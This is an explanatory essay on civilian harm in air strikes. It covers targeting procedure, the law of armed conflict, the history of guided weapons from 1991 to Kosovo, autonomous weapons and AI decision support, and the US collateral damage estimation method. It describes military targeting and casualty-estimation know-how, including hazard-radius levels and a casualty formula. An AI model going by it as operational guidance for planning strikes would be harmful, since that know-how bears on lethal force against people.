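# Civilian harm assessment and the development of precision and autonomous targeting

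## What civilian harm, precision and autonomy mean in air strikes

An air strike is an attack with bombs or missiles from a crewed or uncrewed aircraft, usually against a target on the ground. Civilian harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to the things they depend on, caused by military operations. Since the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies have moved from mostly unguided bombs to mostly guided weapons, which correct their path towards a chosen point or object. Over the same decades, they built procedures to forecast civilian deaths before a strike and investigate them afterwards. They have since added software that helps people find targets, and some states have fielded weapons that can find targets themselves.

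In air strikes, "precision" covers several different abilities, and an air force can improve one without improving another. Public debate often treats changes in these abilities as a single trend towards greater precision.

### From intelligence to assessment

Suppose an air force believes an armed group is running its operations from a house in a town. The example is invented, but a group of writers with experience of military operations described the steps below in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. They drew mainly on American and allied counter-insurgency campaigns, and they caution that many of the procedures would not work against an equally strong enemy, who could force a faster pace and degrade the information behind each decision.

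Analysts start with intelligence, such as drone video or intercepted calls. They must use it to make a positive identification, which in American practice means reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. If nobody is directly watching a targeted house, the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when and how it may use weapons) may require two kinds of verification, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence about a meeting there. If a drone crew loses sight of an enemy fighter, it must identify him again before anyone may fire.

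Planners then check the house against two lists. The no-strike list is a database of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack without special review. It can protect a place only if someone has entered it and kept the entry up to date. The restricted target list contains lawful targets on which commanders have placed limits. For example, they may allow an attack only at night, when fewer civilians are about, or forbid destroying a bridge that friendly troops will need.

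Analysts then make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage if the weapon hits the intended target. They take the radius within which the chosen weapon does harm and look for civilians and protected buildings inside it. If they find any, they alter the attack. A delayed fuze lets the bomb burst inside the target building, so that the interior walls absorb some of the blast. A different direction of approach can throw fragments away from the neighbours, and a shifted aim point can spare the building next door. If civilians remain at risk after these changes, the analysts estimate the number of deaths from factors such as population density, the type of building and the time of day.

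That number helps determine who may approve the strike. The non-combatant cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. An estimate of two deaths, for example, might move the decision from the targeting team to a one-star general. American doctrine has dropped the term, but according to the same writers, the authority to approve a strike still depends on how many civilian deaths the command will tolerate.

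During the attack, one drone may guide the weapon while another watches for people walking into the area. If a strike uses several bombs, commanders may require them to land within seconds of each other so that the later ones do not kill neighbours who have run to help. Afterwards, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment to determine whether the strike had its military effect and whether to strike again. A civilian harm assessment is a separate inquiry into whether the strike harmed civilians, how many it harmed and why. Imagery of a collapsed roof may be enough for the military assessment, but it does not show who was under the roof.

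A planned strike leaves time for these steps. Other targets appear suddenly, such as a vehicle about to drive off or fighters who have opened fire on a patrol. In a firefight, a pilot, drone operator or ground controller makes a shortened estimate on the spot, and self-defence is one of the few grounds for overriding the no-strike list. Pinned-down troops cannot simply withdraw and wait for better information. An article in Just Security that is broadly sympathetic to the military's efforts acknowledges that civilians always run the greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate.

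### The three legal rules

The law of armed conflict makes three main demands of the people who plan and approve a strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, codifies them. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but both accept its core targeting rules as customary law (Markham and Schmitt, 2013, *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*).

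*Distinction* means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Markham and Schmitt hold that an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, but the existence of this rule is listed in Just Security as still disputed.

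*Proportionality* protects civilians whom the attacker does not aim at but expects to harm. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the law judges them by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it unforeseeably kills many people, or unlawful even if by luck it kills no one. The judgement is also highly subjective because there is no common unit for comparing a dead civilian with a destroyed command post.

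*Feasible precautions* are the practicable steps an attacker can take to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. Attackers must consider other weapons, tactics and targets that would serve the same purpose with less harm to civilians, and must give a warning if circumstances permit. The duty depends heavily on what is feasible. For example, a commander may keep a drone on another task instead of using it to watch a targeted house if the other need is greater. Analysis in Just Security still describes this as the more protective rule on the battlefield. Whether it obliges a force that has accurate weapons to use them is disputed.

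Governments can set stricter limits than the law requires. In 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that American counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would kill or injure no civilians.

### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half of the weapons fall. Discrimination here means whether the aim point was a lawful target. It depends on intelligence and judgement much more than on the weapon.

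Writers use "precision" in different senses. Markham and Schmitt use it for the whole ability to find and identify a target, strike it accurately and judge the result. In The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, a researcher who has studied the crews of armed drones uses it only for the size and predictability of the blast. An official who calls a strike precise may mean any of these things.

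The same researcher recounts a strike in which accuracy did not protect civilians. On 29 August 2021, in Kabul, an American Reaper drone fired a Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile, at a Toyota Corolla that the Americans had taken for the car of an important Islamic State target. It was a family's car, and the missile killed ten civilians. Because the car had been misidentified, a more accurate missile would still have killed them, while a less accurate one might have missed. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, called the strike an honest mistake and found no breach of the law of war.

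Earlier in the same war, American aircraft had twice attacked warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Markham and Schmitt note that those weapons, too, landed exactly where the crews aimed them, and they blame the targeting process. Accurate weapons can also help an attacker who does not want to spare civilians. In 2016 Amnesty International reported Russian air attacks on Syrian hospitals, with six medical facilities bombed in three months. The direct hits suggest that the aircraft and weapons worked well.

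### Three routes to civilian death

When an attacker intends to spare civilians, civilians still die in three main ways. One is misidentification, an attack on civilians or a civilian object mistaken for a military target, which is how the Kabul family died. Better guidance cannot prevent this, because a satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates and cannot detect whether the people there are civilians.

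Air strikes kill bystanders even when they hit real military targets. Sometimes the attacker included these people in its estimate of civilian deaths and judged the number acceptable. At other times nobody knew they were there, because overhead cameras cannot see through roofs or into tunnels. Guidance helps, but the warhead limits how much. A 2,000-pound bomb can kill people several hundred metres away, so missing by three metres instead of thirty makes little difference to a family across the street. Accuracy helps more when planners use it to choose a smaller warhead or a safer aim point. Even a Hellfire missile, which originally carried about 20 pounds of explosive, has a blast radius of several metres.

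Of the ways that air strikes come to harm civilians, guidance affects weapon failure most directly, because it reduces the scatter that sent unguided bombs into neighbouring streets. But guidance can also fail, as when light cloud breaks the laser beam that a laser-guided missile follows. American policy on weapon autonomy lists malfunctions, software errors, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of failure.

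Better guidance reduces the number of stray weapons and some bystander deaths per target, but it does not reduce misidentification. It may also change which targets an air force attacks. Markham and Schmitt observe that strikes on individual insurgents who live among civilians are usually practicable only with advanced precision capabilities. In such strikes, the target's identity and the presence of bystanders are both hard to establish. To reduce misidentification, an air force needs better recognition of what is at the aim point, which is where machines that find or select targets become relevant.

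### Weapons that select and software that proposes

International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress. Much of the debate relies instead on the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

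Under the 2023 wording, a semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. It may still perform other functions itself, such as tracking the target and homing in on it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target and explodes, were semi-autonomous because a person flew the drone and chose the target, though the drone could continue the pursuit if the data link failed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could do this with enemy radars, so it arguably meets the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A weapon is autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can call off an attack,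 because the weapon still selects the target.

The definitions do not always make the boundary clear. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The same article gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against one such formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area, and whether a person has still selected those tanks. Autonomy also depends on how a force chooses to use its equipment. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage.

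A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. American forces use one, the Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting. Such software does not fire weapons, and the Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems from the directive's scope. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that targeting software should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because the lethal decision is moving from the munition to the program that directs it. Their argument is about where warfare is heading and does not measure present practice, but some lawmakers share the concern. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's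 *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

A learned targeting system is a decision-support system or weapon that developers have trained on data to recognise or rank targets. They typically supply many labelled images, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, so they don't have to write a rule for what a bomber looks like. Learning is separate from autonomy, since a weapon that homes on radar emissions can select its own target without any training data. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones were equipped with computer vision, which normally relies on such training, to identify and prioritise targets. Operators still selected the final target groups on their screens.

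A learned system can behave differently in the field than it did in testing, so someone has to keep monitoring it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

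### Approval and control

A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) gave the usual reassurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. This establishes who must answer for a strike, but not how much control that person had over it. A decision-support system can reduce that control even when every approval step remains in place.

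Software that proposes more targets can leave less time to check each one. In an invented example, a targeting team has ten hours a day to check proposed targets. It can spend an hour on each of ten targets proposed by analysts, but only three minutes on each of two hundred proposed by software. Three minutes is enough to confirm that the screen shows a building and a set of coordinates, but not to find out who lives there. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and a team that has seen many sound proposals in a row has little reason to suspect the next.

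The software also determines which candidate targets reach the team, in what order, and with what evidence. An approver who never sees last month's video of children in the courtyard cannot take it into account. The software can also weaken the requirement for two forms of verification. If it has already used the phone intercept to pick out the house, an officer who then cites the intercept as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

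## Why air forces turned to guided weapons

Air forces bought guided weapons for several reasons. Governments want to protect their own crews and, to varying degrees, to avoid killing civilians. Guided bombs are also more efficient, because a single aircraft can do work that once took a fleet.

Much of the evidence on American motives comes from *Chasing Success* (Sewall 2016), a history of the US Air Force's efforts to reduce civilian harm. Sarah Sewall is a former Pentagon official, and the Air Force's own university press published the book. She admires those efforts, but she writes that airmen took up civilian protection to regain their freedom of action after civilian deaths repeatedly led politicians and senior commanders to restrict bombing. In her account, the airmen already believed that they were acting lawfully and ethically.

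### Protecting crews and protecting civilians

A crew dropping unguided bombs has to trade its own safety against accuracy. The longer a bomb falls, the further aiming errors and unexpected winds carry it off target, so a pilot has to fly within range of guns and shoulder-launched missiles to hit something small. The heavy bombers of the Second World War mostly stayed high and made up for their inaccuracy by dropping large numbers of bombs. By one calculation, 108 B-17 bombers carrying 1,080 airmen had to drop 648 bombs for a 96 per cent chance of two hits on a German power plant. In 1991 a single aircraft with a crew of one or two could expect the same result from two laser-guided bombs. This put far fewer airmen in danger, and people living near the plant would no longer be exposed to hundreds of stray bombs.

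Protecting aircrews and sparing civilians are compatible aims until the crew has to identify a target. A bomb released from a great height may land exactly where the crew aims it, but from that height a column of refugees on tractors can look like a column of troops. Flying lower or waiting for a better view helps the civilians but may put the crew at greater risk.

Sometimes the people at risk are soldiers on the ground. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, described such a case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16 fighters escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings in self-defence, but he and his wingman held back because their 500-pound bombs would have wrecked the houses next door and the enemy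 fire did not seem to be hitting much. He might have chosen differently if vehicles had been exploding. A gunship arrived fifteen minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

American planners in 1991 were fairly open that protecting aircraft and aircrews came before protecting civilians. According to the official history of the air war, which Sewall quotes, they took steps to reduce civilian casualties as far as was "consistent with allowable risk to aircraft and aircrews".

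### The Gulf War and the Al Firdos bunker

Guided weapons became famous in the Gulf War, although they were only about 8 per cent of the munitions used. The Pentagon released video of bombs flying down the airshafts of buildings, and viewers could easily conclude that the whole campaign looked like that. Guided weapons were the norm in built-up areas, though. Pilots had orders not to release a bomb if they could not positively identify the target or doubted that the bomb would guide properly because of cloud.

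On 13 February 1991, two F-117 stealth aircraft dropped laser-guided, bunker-piercing bombs on a shelter in Amiriyah, a middle-class suburb of Baghdad. The Americans called it the Al Firdos bunker. CIA analysts believed that it was a wartime command post and that the Iraqi secret police had moved in. A sign outside, in English and Arabic, identified it as a public shelter. Air planners at first kept it off the target list because they thought the evidence of military use was too thin, then added it as more intelligence arrived. A key intelligence officer found no sign that civilians were sheltering there, but families were sleeping inside. Iraq's foreign minister first put the dead at 400, and his government later gave the United Nations a figure of 204. Even by the lower figure, Sewall points out, more Iraqi civilians died in this attack than US combatants in the entire war.

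The bombs, like the missile in Kabul, had worked as designed. The strike changed who chose the targets. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that another such strike would break up the coalition and began to question whether each proposed target was necessary. Commanders stopped bombing urban areas for five days and put bunkers and bridges in Baghdad off limits. In the two weeks before the war ended, aircraft hit only five more targets in the city. An official study of the war's lessons concluded that the deaths had effectively ended the strategic air campaign against Baghdad.

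General Chuck Horner, who commanded the air war, thought the restrictions were less absolute than that, and maintained that he could have got permission to strike any target that was important enough. David Deptula, then a lieutenant colonel planning the strikes, later argued that Powell had drawn the wrong lesson. He said that intelligence received afterwards indicated Saddam Hussein had taken the bombing as a sign that the Americans were becoming serious, and that the coalition should have pressed harder.

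Sewall traces the restrictions to fear of losing Arab and European partners, whose bases, money and political support the war depended on. The pressure did not come from the American public. In a poll after the strike, 80 per cent of Americans blamed the Iraqi government for the deaths, and only 13 per cent said that the United States should take greater precautions. Dependence on allies helps explain why aversion to civilian deaths varies so much between wars, because a government that needs allies has to worry about what their citizens see on television.

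Guided weapons also let the coalition harm civilians indirectly, in ways that cameras did not record. The attacks on Iraq's electrical system did more lasting damage than planners had expected, and water and medical services depend on electricity. Sewall writes that the destruction contributed to disease and death among as many as 100,000 civilians, and notes that international sanctions made the effects worse.

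### What the post-war studies found

After the war, the Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a study in several volumes by a team under the scholar Eliot Cohen. Its conclusions were more cautious than the videos had led people to expect. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and it reported that planners had known about only a small part of the Iraqi nuclear programme. In both cases the difficulty was finding the targets. Cohen thought a fundamental change in warfare was possible, provided that the United States kept investing in certain technologies and also changed its organisation and methods.

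GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that many claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department about laser-guided bombs, the F-117 and the Tomahawk cruise missile were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. One of these claims was that each target needed only one laser-guided bomb. GAO found that for each target the coalition destroyed, it had delivered an average of 11 tons of guided munitions, the weight of eleven 2,000-pound bombs, and 44 tons of unguided ones.

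None of this slowed the purchases. GAO noted in 1996 that the Defense Department's main post-Cold War review of its forces had cited the effectiveness of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in the Gulf War to support its advice on what to buy.

### From laser beams to satellite coordinates

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or a soldier on the ground keeps on the target, so it depends on clear air. GAO found that sensors used in the Gulf War performed worse than the Defense Department had reported, or failed altogether, at greater heights or in cloud, smoke, dust and high humidity. Their manufacturers had sold them as working in all or adverse weather. A crew that climbs for safety puts more weather between itself and the target.

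In 1992 the Air Force began developing the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a tail kit with movable fins that ground crews fit to existing bombs to make them guided. The kit steers the bomb to a set of coordinates using satellite positioning, which works through cloud. Markham and Schmitt put the price at $22,000 a kit and the circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs land, at less than twenty feet from as far as fifteen miles away. Before JDAM, the accurate option in bad weather was the cruise missile, at about $1.5 million each. A former Air Force chief of staff complained in 1996 that a campaign fought with cruise missiles would quickly bankrupt the country.

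The case for JDAM was therefore mostly about weather, price and distance. With a laser-guided bomb, a person usually keeps the target in view until impact, and may notice a bus pulling up. The crew of an aircraft carrying satellite-guided bombs can release them through solid cloud without seeing the target, and so relies on the work that produced the coordinates.

JDAM was first used in combat in the Kosovo war of 1999. The best-known example of its weakness came on 7 May, when an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had picked the wrong building. The bombs killed three Chinese citizens. President Clinton called the bombing the worst political setback of the conflict, and NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, suspended bombing in the city for several days.

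### Kosovo and the 15,000-foot floor

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces' abuses against Kosovo's Albanian population. Since the purpose was humanitarian, killing civilians was especially damaging. But Clark also made protecting aircraft a chief measure of the campaign's success, because he expected that losing crews might lead allied governments to withdraw their support. He saw this mainly as an American political necessity, and he knew that it conflicted with protecting civilians.

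Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, ordered pilots to stay above 15,000 feet, out of reach of small arms and shoulder-launched missiles, though larger anti-aircraft missiles could still reach them. Experts considered 15,000 feet the best height for releasing guided weapons, but flying that high made it harder to see what was on the ground. Short later said that under the limits he had set, it was "inevitable that we were going to drop a bad bomb".

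On 12 April, NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica as a passenger train was crossing it, then attacked again. About a dozen civilians died. Two days later, near Djakovica, aircraft fired on a convoy of tractors and wagons that a pilot had apparently mistaken for a military column. The attack killed more than 70 Albanian refugees, who were among the people NATO had gone to war to protect.

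Short continued to defend the altitude floor. But allied governments were under pressure at home, and the Air Force did not want to lose the option of striking whole categories of target, such as bridges. Short's deputy, Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, suggested letting pilots descend to 8,000 feet, and lower to verify a target. The change went into the pilots' instructions soon after the Djakovica attack. It is one of the clearest cases of an air force accepting more danger to its crews because of civilian deaths. Sewall says plainly that commanders made the change to hold the alliance together.

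NATO lost no one to enemy fire during the campaign. Yugoslav forces shot down two American aircraft, but rescuers recovered both pilots. Two US Army helicopter crewmen died in a training accident in Albania.

Human Rights Watch investigated on the ground and reported in 2000 that about 500 civilians had died in 90 separate incidents. Sewall gives a similar number of deaths but only 30 incidents, and the count from the field investigation is the better guide. By her account, twelve incidents caused two-thirds of the deaths, which suggests that a few failures of identification or judgement accounted for most of the harm. This concentration also gave each failure more political weight, because reporters could visit the scene and name the dead. The Gulf War had killed an estimated 3,000 Iraqi civilians in a shorter campaign, but outcry over individual strikes had been much rarer.

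A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also reviewed the bombing. It reported in 2000 that there was nothing inherently unlawful about flying above the reach of air defences, although commanders still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones. It thought the crews at Djakovica could have benefited from an earlier look at lower altitude, but it did not find the recklessness needed for a criminal charge. It recommended no investigation of the campaign. Its report says little about whether NATO could have done better, because the committee relied largely on public documents, NATO answered its questions in general terms, and it was deciding the much narrower question of whether anyone should face prosecution.

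The share of munitions that were guided fell and then recovered between 1995 and 2003. It was 69 per cent in NATO's short Bosnian campaign of 1995, but only about a third in Kosovo, where the bombing lasted far longer than planners had expected and the United States nearly ran out of some of its most suitable weapons. The share rose to 65 per cent in the opening phase of the Afghan war in 2001 and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003, according to Markham and Schmitt.

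### Smaller bombs and bombs that do not explode

By the late 1990s, the size of the explosion had become a more obvious problem than the miss distance. American pilots patrolling the no-fly zones over Iraq found that Iraqi forces parked anti-aircraft missiles beside mosques and houses. Deptula, by then a brigadier general commanding the northern patrols, told a ground crew to load a laser-guided 500-pound bomb with no explosive in it, reasoning that the impact alone would wreck a missile launcher. The idea worked imperfectly, as some of these inert bombs skipped off the ground and ended up far from the target.

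The United States then developed weapons specifically to limit damage around a target. In 2001 the Air Force ordered the 250-pound Small Diameter Bomb. A version called the Focused Lethality Munition has a carbon-fibre case instead of a steel one. Steel cases break into fragments that kill people far beyond the blast, whereas the carbon fibre disintegrates. Tungsten particles mixed into the explosive help confine the destruction to a zone a few metres across. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, engineers took 98 days to produce a canister that scatters metal rods without exploding, and American aircraft used it to knock antennas off roofs. A 500-pound bomb with a composite case reached Afghanistan in 2011.

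The most extreme example is the R9X, a variant of the Hellfire missile that carries blades instead of an explosive warhead. The blades spring out just before impact and can kill a person in a car while leaving people a few metres away unhurt. The US government has published little about it, and most of what outsiders know comes from press reports since 2019 and photographs of wreckage.

The stated reasons for these weapons explicitly include reducing civilian harm, unlike the case for JDAM, but they usually also include the military benefit of doing so. According to one statement of need quoted by Sewall, less collateral damage would let commanders "place previously off-limits targets at risk". Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015, planners of the campaign against Islamic State in Syria said approval for a strike could take more than 45 days, because some targets required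 complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. For planners, a bomb with a smaller lethal radius is a way to get such strikes approved faster. Whether it reduces civilian harm overall then depends partly on how many extra strikes it permits.

### Three theories of casualty-averse war

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, gave the best-known explanation of why rich countries avoid losses among their own soldiers. In the mid-1990s, he argued that these countries had entered an age of "post-heroic" war. In his view, earlier societies accepted deaths in battle more easily because families had many children and expected to lose some of them to disease, while families with one or two children will not accept such deaths. Luttwak concluded that rich countries should stop planning for quick, decisive victories and fight patiently, with blockades and air power. Kosovo fits his account fairly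 well. But tolerance for losses can change much faster than family size, as it did in the United States within a few years of the attacks of September 2001. His theory also largely leaves out foreign civilians, whose deaths stopped the bombing of Baghdad.

The British sociologist Martin Shaw argued in *The New Western Way of War* (2005) that Western governments manage war mainly as a political risk to themselves. They lower that risk by transferring physical danger from their own soldiers, first to the enemy and local allies and then to civilians. In his account, governments do not intend to kill civilians, but they choose methods that will predictably kill some, in numbers small enough for voters to overlook, and call each case an accident.

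The original altitude floor in Kosovo closely fits what Shaw describes. The decision to lower it is harder for his argument to explain, since it moved some of the danger back to the pilots, although he could reply that civilian deaths had by then become the larger political risk. Sewall raises a different difficulty. Changing the direction of an attack or choosing a smaller bomb can spare civilians without putting the crew at greater risk, and she argues that armed forces have many such options still to find. Shaw's argument is strongest where those options have run out and someone must go closer to look.

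Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2002 that the right to kill in war depends on both sides being in danger. In his view, soldiers may kill one another, even though most have done nothing wrong as individuals, because each threatens the other. If one side can strike without any risk, its enemies no longer threaten it, and it loses the usual justification for killing them. Its use of force then looks more like policing, in which force is justified only against people who are themselves guilty. Kahn called this a paradox because every army rightly tries to protect its own soldiers, but weakens its right to kill as it succeeds.

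One objection is that soldiers can threaten people other than their attackers. Yugoslav troops could do little to harm a pilot at 15,000 feet, but they were driving Kosovo Albanians from their homes, and defending those people could justify attacking the troops. This objection is strongest for wars of rescue. Kahn's comparison with policing still holds for a strike on a suspect who poses no immediate danger to anyone, and it makes correct identification even more important.

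### Whether efficiency explains it better

The history also fits a simpler explanation, in which air forces wanted precision because it destroys more targets with fewer aircraft, and the benefit to civilians was a side effect. Cantwell comes close to saying this. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aim is to kill the enemy first, and that fewer civilian casualties are a "collateral effect" of that aim.

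The timing supports this view. American forces used guided bombs against bridges in Burma during the Second World War and laser-guided bombs on a large scale in Vietnam, well before anyone restricted a campaign because of a strike on a single bunker. The gains were also very large. Markham and Schmitt cite a comparison by the political scientist Robert Pape, in which each guided munition in the Gulf War destroyed about fifty times as much heavy equipment as each bomb dropped on a German division during the breakout from Normandy. The two battlefields were very different, and GAO's tonnage figures give reason to treat such ratios with caution, but even if the true ratio were several times smaller, air forces would still have had a strong reason to buy guided weapons. General Lee Butler, the former head of the Air Force's nuclear bomber command, warned after the Gulf War that bombers able to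 drop only unguided bombs from 40,000 feet would be left out of the next war.

Efficiency does not explain every design choice, though. An air force that cared only about destroying targets would not pay for a bomb case that throws fewer fragments, or take the explosive out of a bomb. The carbon-fibre case shows this better than the Small Diameter Bomb does, because all it adds is safety for people nearby. The smaller bomb also lets an aircraft carry more weapons and so attack more targets in one flight. Sewall reports that many planners considered such weapons virtually irrelevant to a major war, which suggests that the Air Force bought them for campaigns in which civilian deaths could stop it from bombing.

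A proposal from Colonel Tom Ehrhard, an Air Force officer who had served in Afghanistan, is a clearer test of how much concern for civilians mattered on its own. He wanted a fuze that would keep a bomb from arming if it failed to find its laser spot, or if the pilot needed to call it off at the last moment. The fuze would have stopped some stray bombs from exploding, but it would not have destroyed more targets or made new ones possible to attack. A fuze specialist at Eglin Air Force Base told him that it would be easy to design and that every bomb should have one. Ehrhard then spent years looking for an office that would fund it. By his account, nobody disputed the idea on its merits, but no programme had a requirement for it, and whenever a general approved it, the staff below waited for that general to move on.

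## How civilian deaths are estimated before a strike

Approval for a strike depends partly on a forecast of who else the bomb will hurt, so using a smaller bomb can get the strike approved sooner. American forces make this forecast by a standard method, which NATO has also approved for its combat operations, according to Just Security. The fullest public description of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction that the Department of Defense released in 2011. A later edition (2015) is also public. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some of the rules may have changed since 2015.

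The method covers drones as well as crewed aircraft. Manes (2010), a lawyer in a case about records on targeted killing, reproduces a letter in which the Defense Department said that it generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft.

An estimate informs the commander's decision but does not determine it. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as a balance of science and art and accept that other considerations, such as the risk to friendly forces, may outweigh its result. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents estimation as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework.

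### Searching around the target

The method starts with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects in the area the weapon would affect? Could another weapon or form of attack spare them and still achieve the strike's purpose? If not, how many civilians will the strike kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive compared with the military gain, and must a more senior commander decide?

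The analyst works through up to five levels, at each one drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If the area is clear, the analyst rates the strike "low" and can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst rates it "high" and moves to the next level, which shrinks the area by restricting how the crew may attack.

The size of the hazard area depends on the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the warhead with the likely error in placing it. A bomb may miss its aim point, and the coordinates of the aim point may be slightly wrong. For each error, weapons specialists take the distance that covers 90 per cent of cases. They square the two distances, add them and take the square root, so hypothetical errors of 3 and 4 metres would give a total of 5 metres. In the early levels, the warhead's reach is the distance beyond which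 a person standing on open ground in summer clothing has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound.

Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory, measured from the edge of the whole target site. The analyst searches this area for places on the no-strike list, then for places that should be on the list but aren't. Imagery for the search may be up to 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggests the area has changed. The analyst also checks whether the target has a civilian use, and whether an attack could release chemicals or cause a flood. In the 2009 edition, a target that meets any of these conditions needs a casualty estimate, however carefully planners arrange the attack.

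A place can lose its protection if the enemy starts using it for military purposes. The regional command then gives it a second, "hostile" code in the intelligence database, moves it from the no-strike list to a target list, and records the date and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may do this. Except in self-defence, forces can skip the transfer only if intelligence confirms the place's hostile use and the target is urgent. The original civilian code stays in the database, and the Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews in case the place returns to civilian use. The later case of an Iranian school involves an outdated military entry for a building that had become civilian.

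### Changing the attack before counting people

At Level 2, the analyst assumes a guided weapon and normally measures from the aim point instead of the edge of the site. This alone can take a neighbouring street out of the hazard area. Unguided bombs cannot get a low rating at this level because they scatter too widely.

Level 3 accounts for the particular warhead and fuze. A delayed fuze can let a bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground absorbs most of the fragments. The explosion also throws earth and rock out of the crater, and the tables give a separate hazard radius for this debris.

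At Level 4, the analyst assumes that nearby civilians are indoors, protected from fragments, and that the main danger to them is a collapsing building. The radius is now the distance beyond which a building of a given type should suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage. For bombs, the crew must use a fuze that delays the explosion until the weapon is underground or inside the target. If intelligence points to people outdoors, such as a crowd at a football match, the analyst has to account for them separately.

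The direction of attack matters because bombs tend to land beyond the aim point and throw most of their fragments forwards. In 2009, a low rating at Level 4 required an aircrew to approach from a stated direction. By the 2015 edition, directions that came only from the estimation method had become recommendations. Planners can also account for a solid building between the bomb and the neighbours.

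Some changes protect one group of civilians but endanger another. A shell that bursts in the air is less likely to bring down a house but more likely to hit people in the street with fragments. Restrictions can also make an attack more likely to fail. A bomb that explodes underground may not destroy its target, and an approach that is safer for people nearby may take the aircraft over an anti-aircraft gun. The Joint Chiefs therefore present each level as a balance between the risks to civilians, the mission and the force.

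### The casualty estimate

If civilians remain in the hazard area after these changes, the analyst goes to Level 5 and estimates how many of them the strike will kill or injure. In general form, the calculation is:

**expected casualties = floor area within the effects radius × people per unit of area at that hour × share of those people expected to become casualties**

In a hypothetical strike, 400 square metres of a neighbouring building lie within the radius. At the planned hour, the building holds 5 people per 100 square metres, so 20 people are within the radius. If planners expect half of them to become casualties, the estimate is 10. The command that planned the strike may approve it if the cut-off value is 10, but the decision goes to a higher authority if the cut-off is 5.

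The American worksheet is cruder than this example because the share can only be 1 or 0.25. It is 1 for everyone outdoors within the radius and for everyone in a building with any part in the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that reaches only into the outer half. The 20 people in the example would therefore count as either 20 casualties or 5, and moving the aim point by a metre or two could change the estimate from one to the other.

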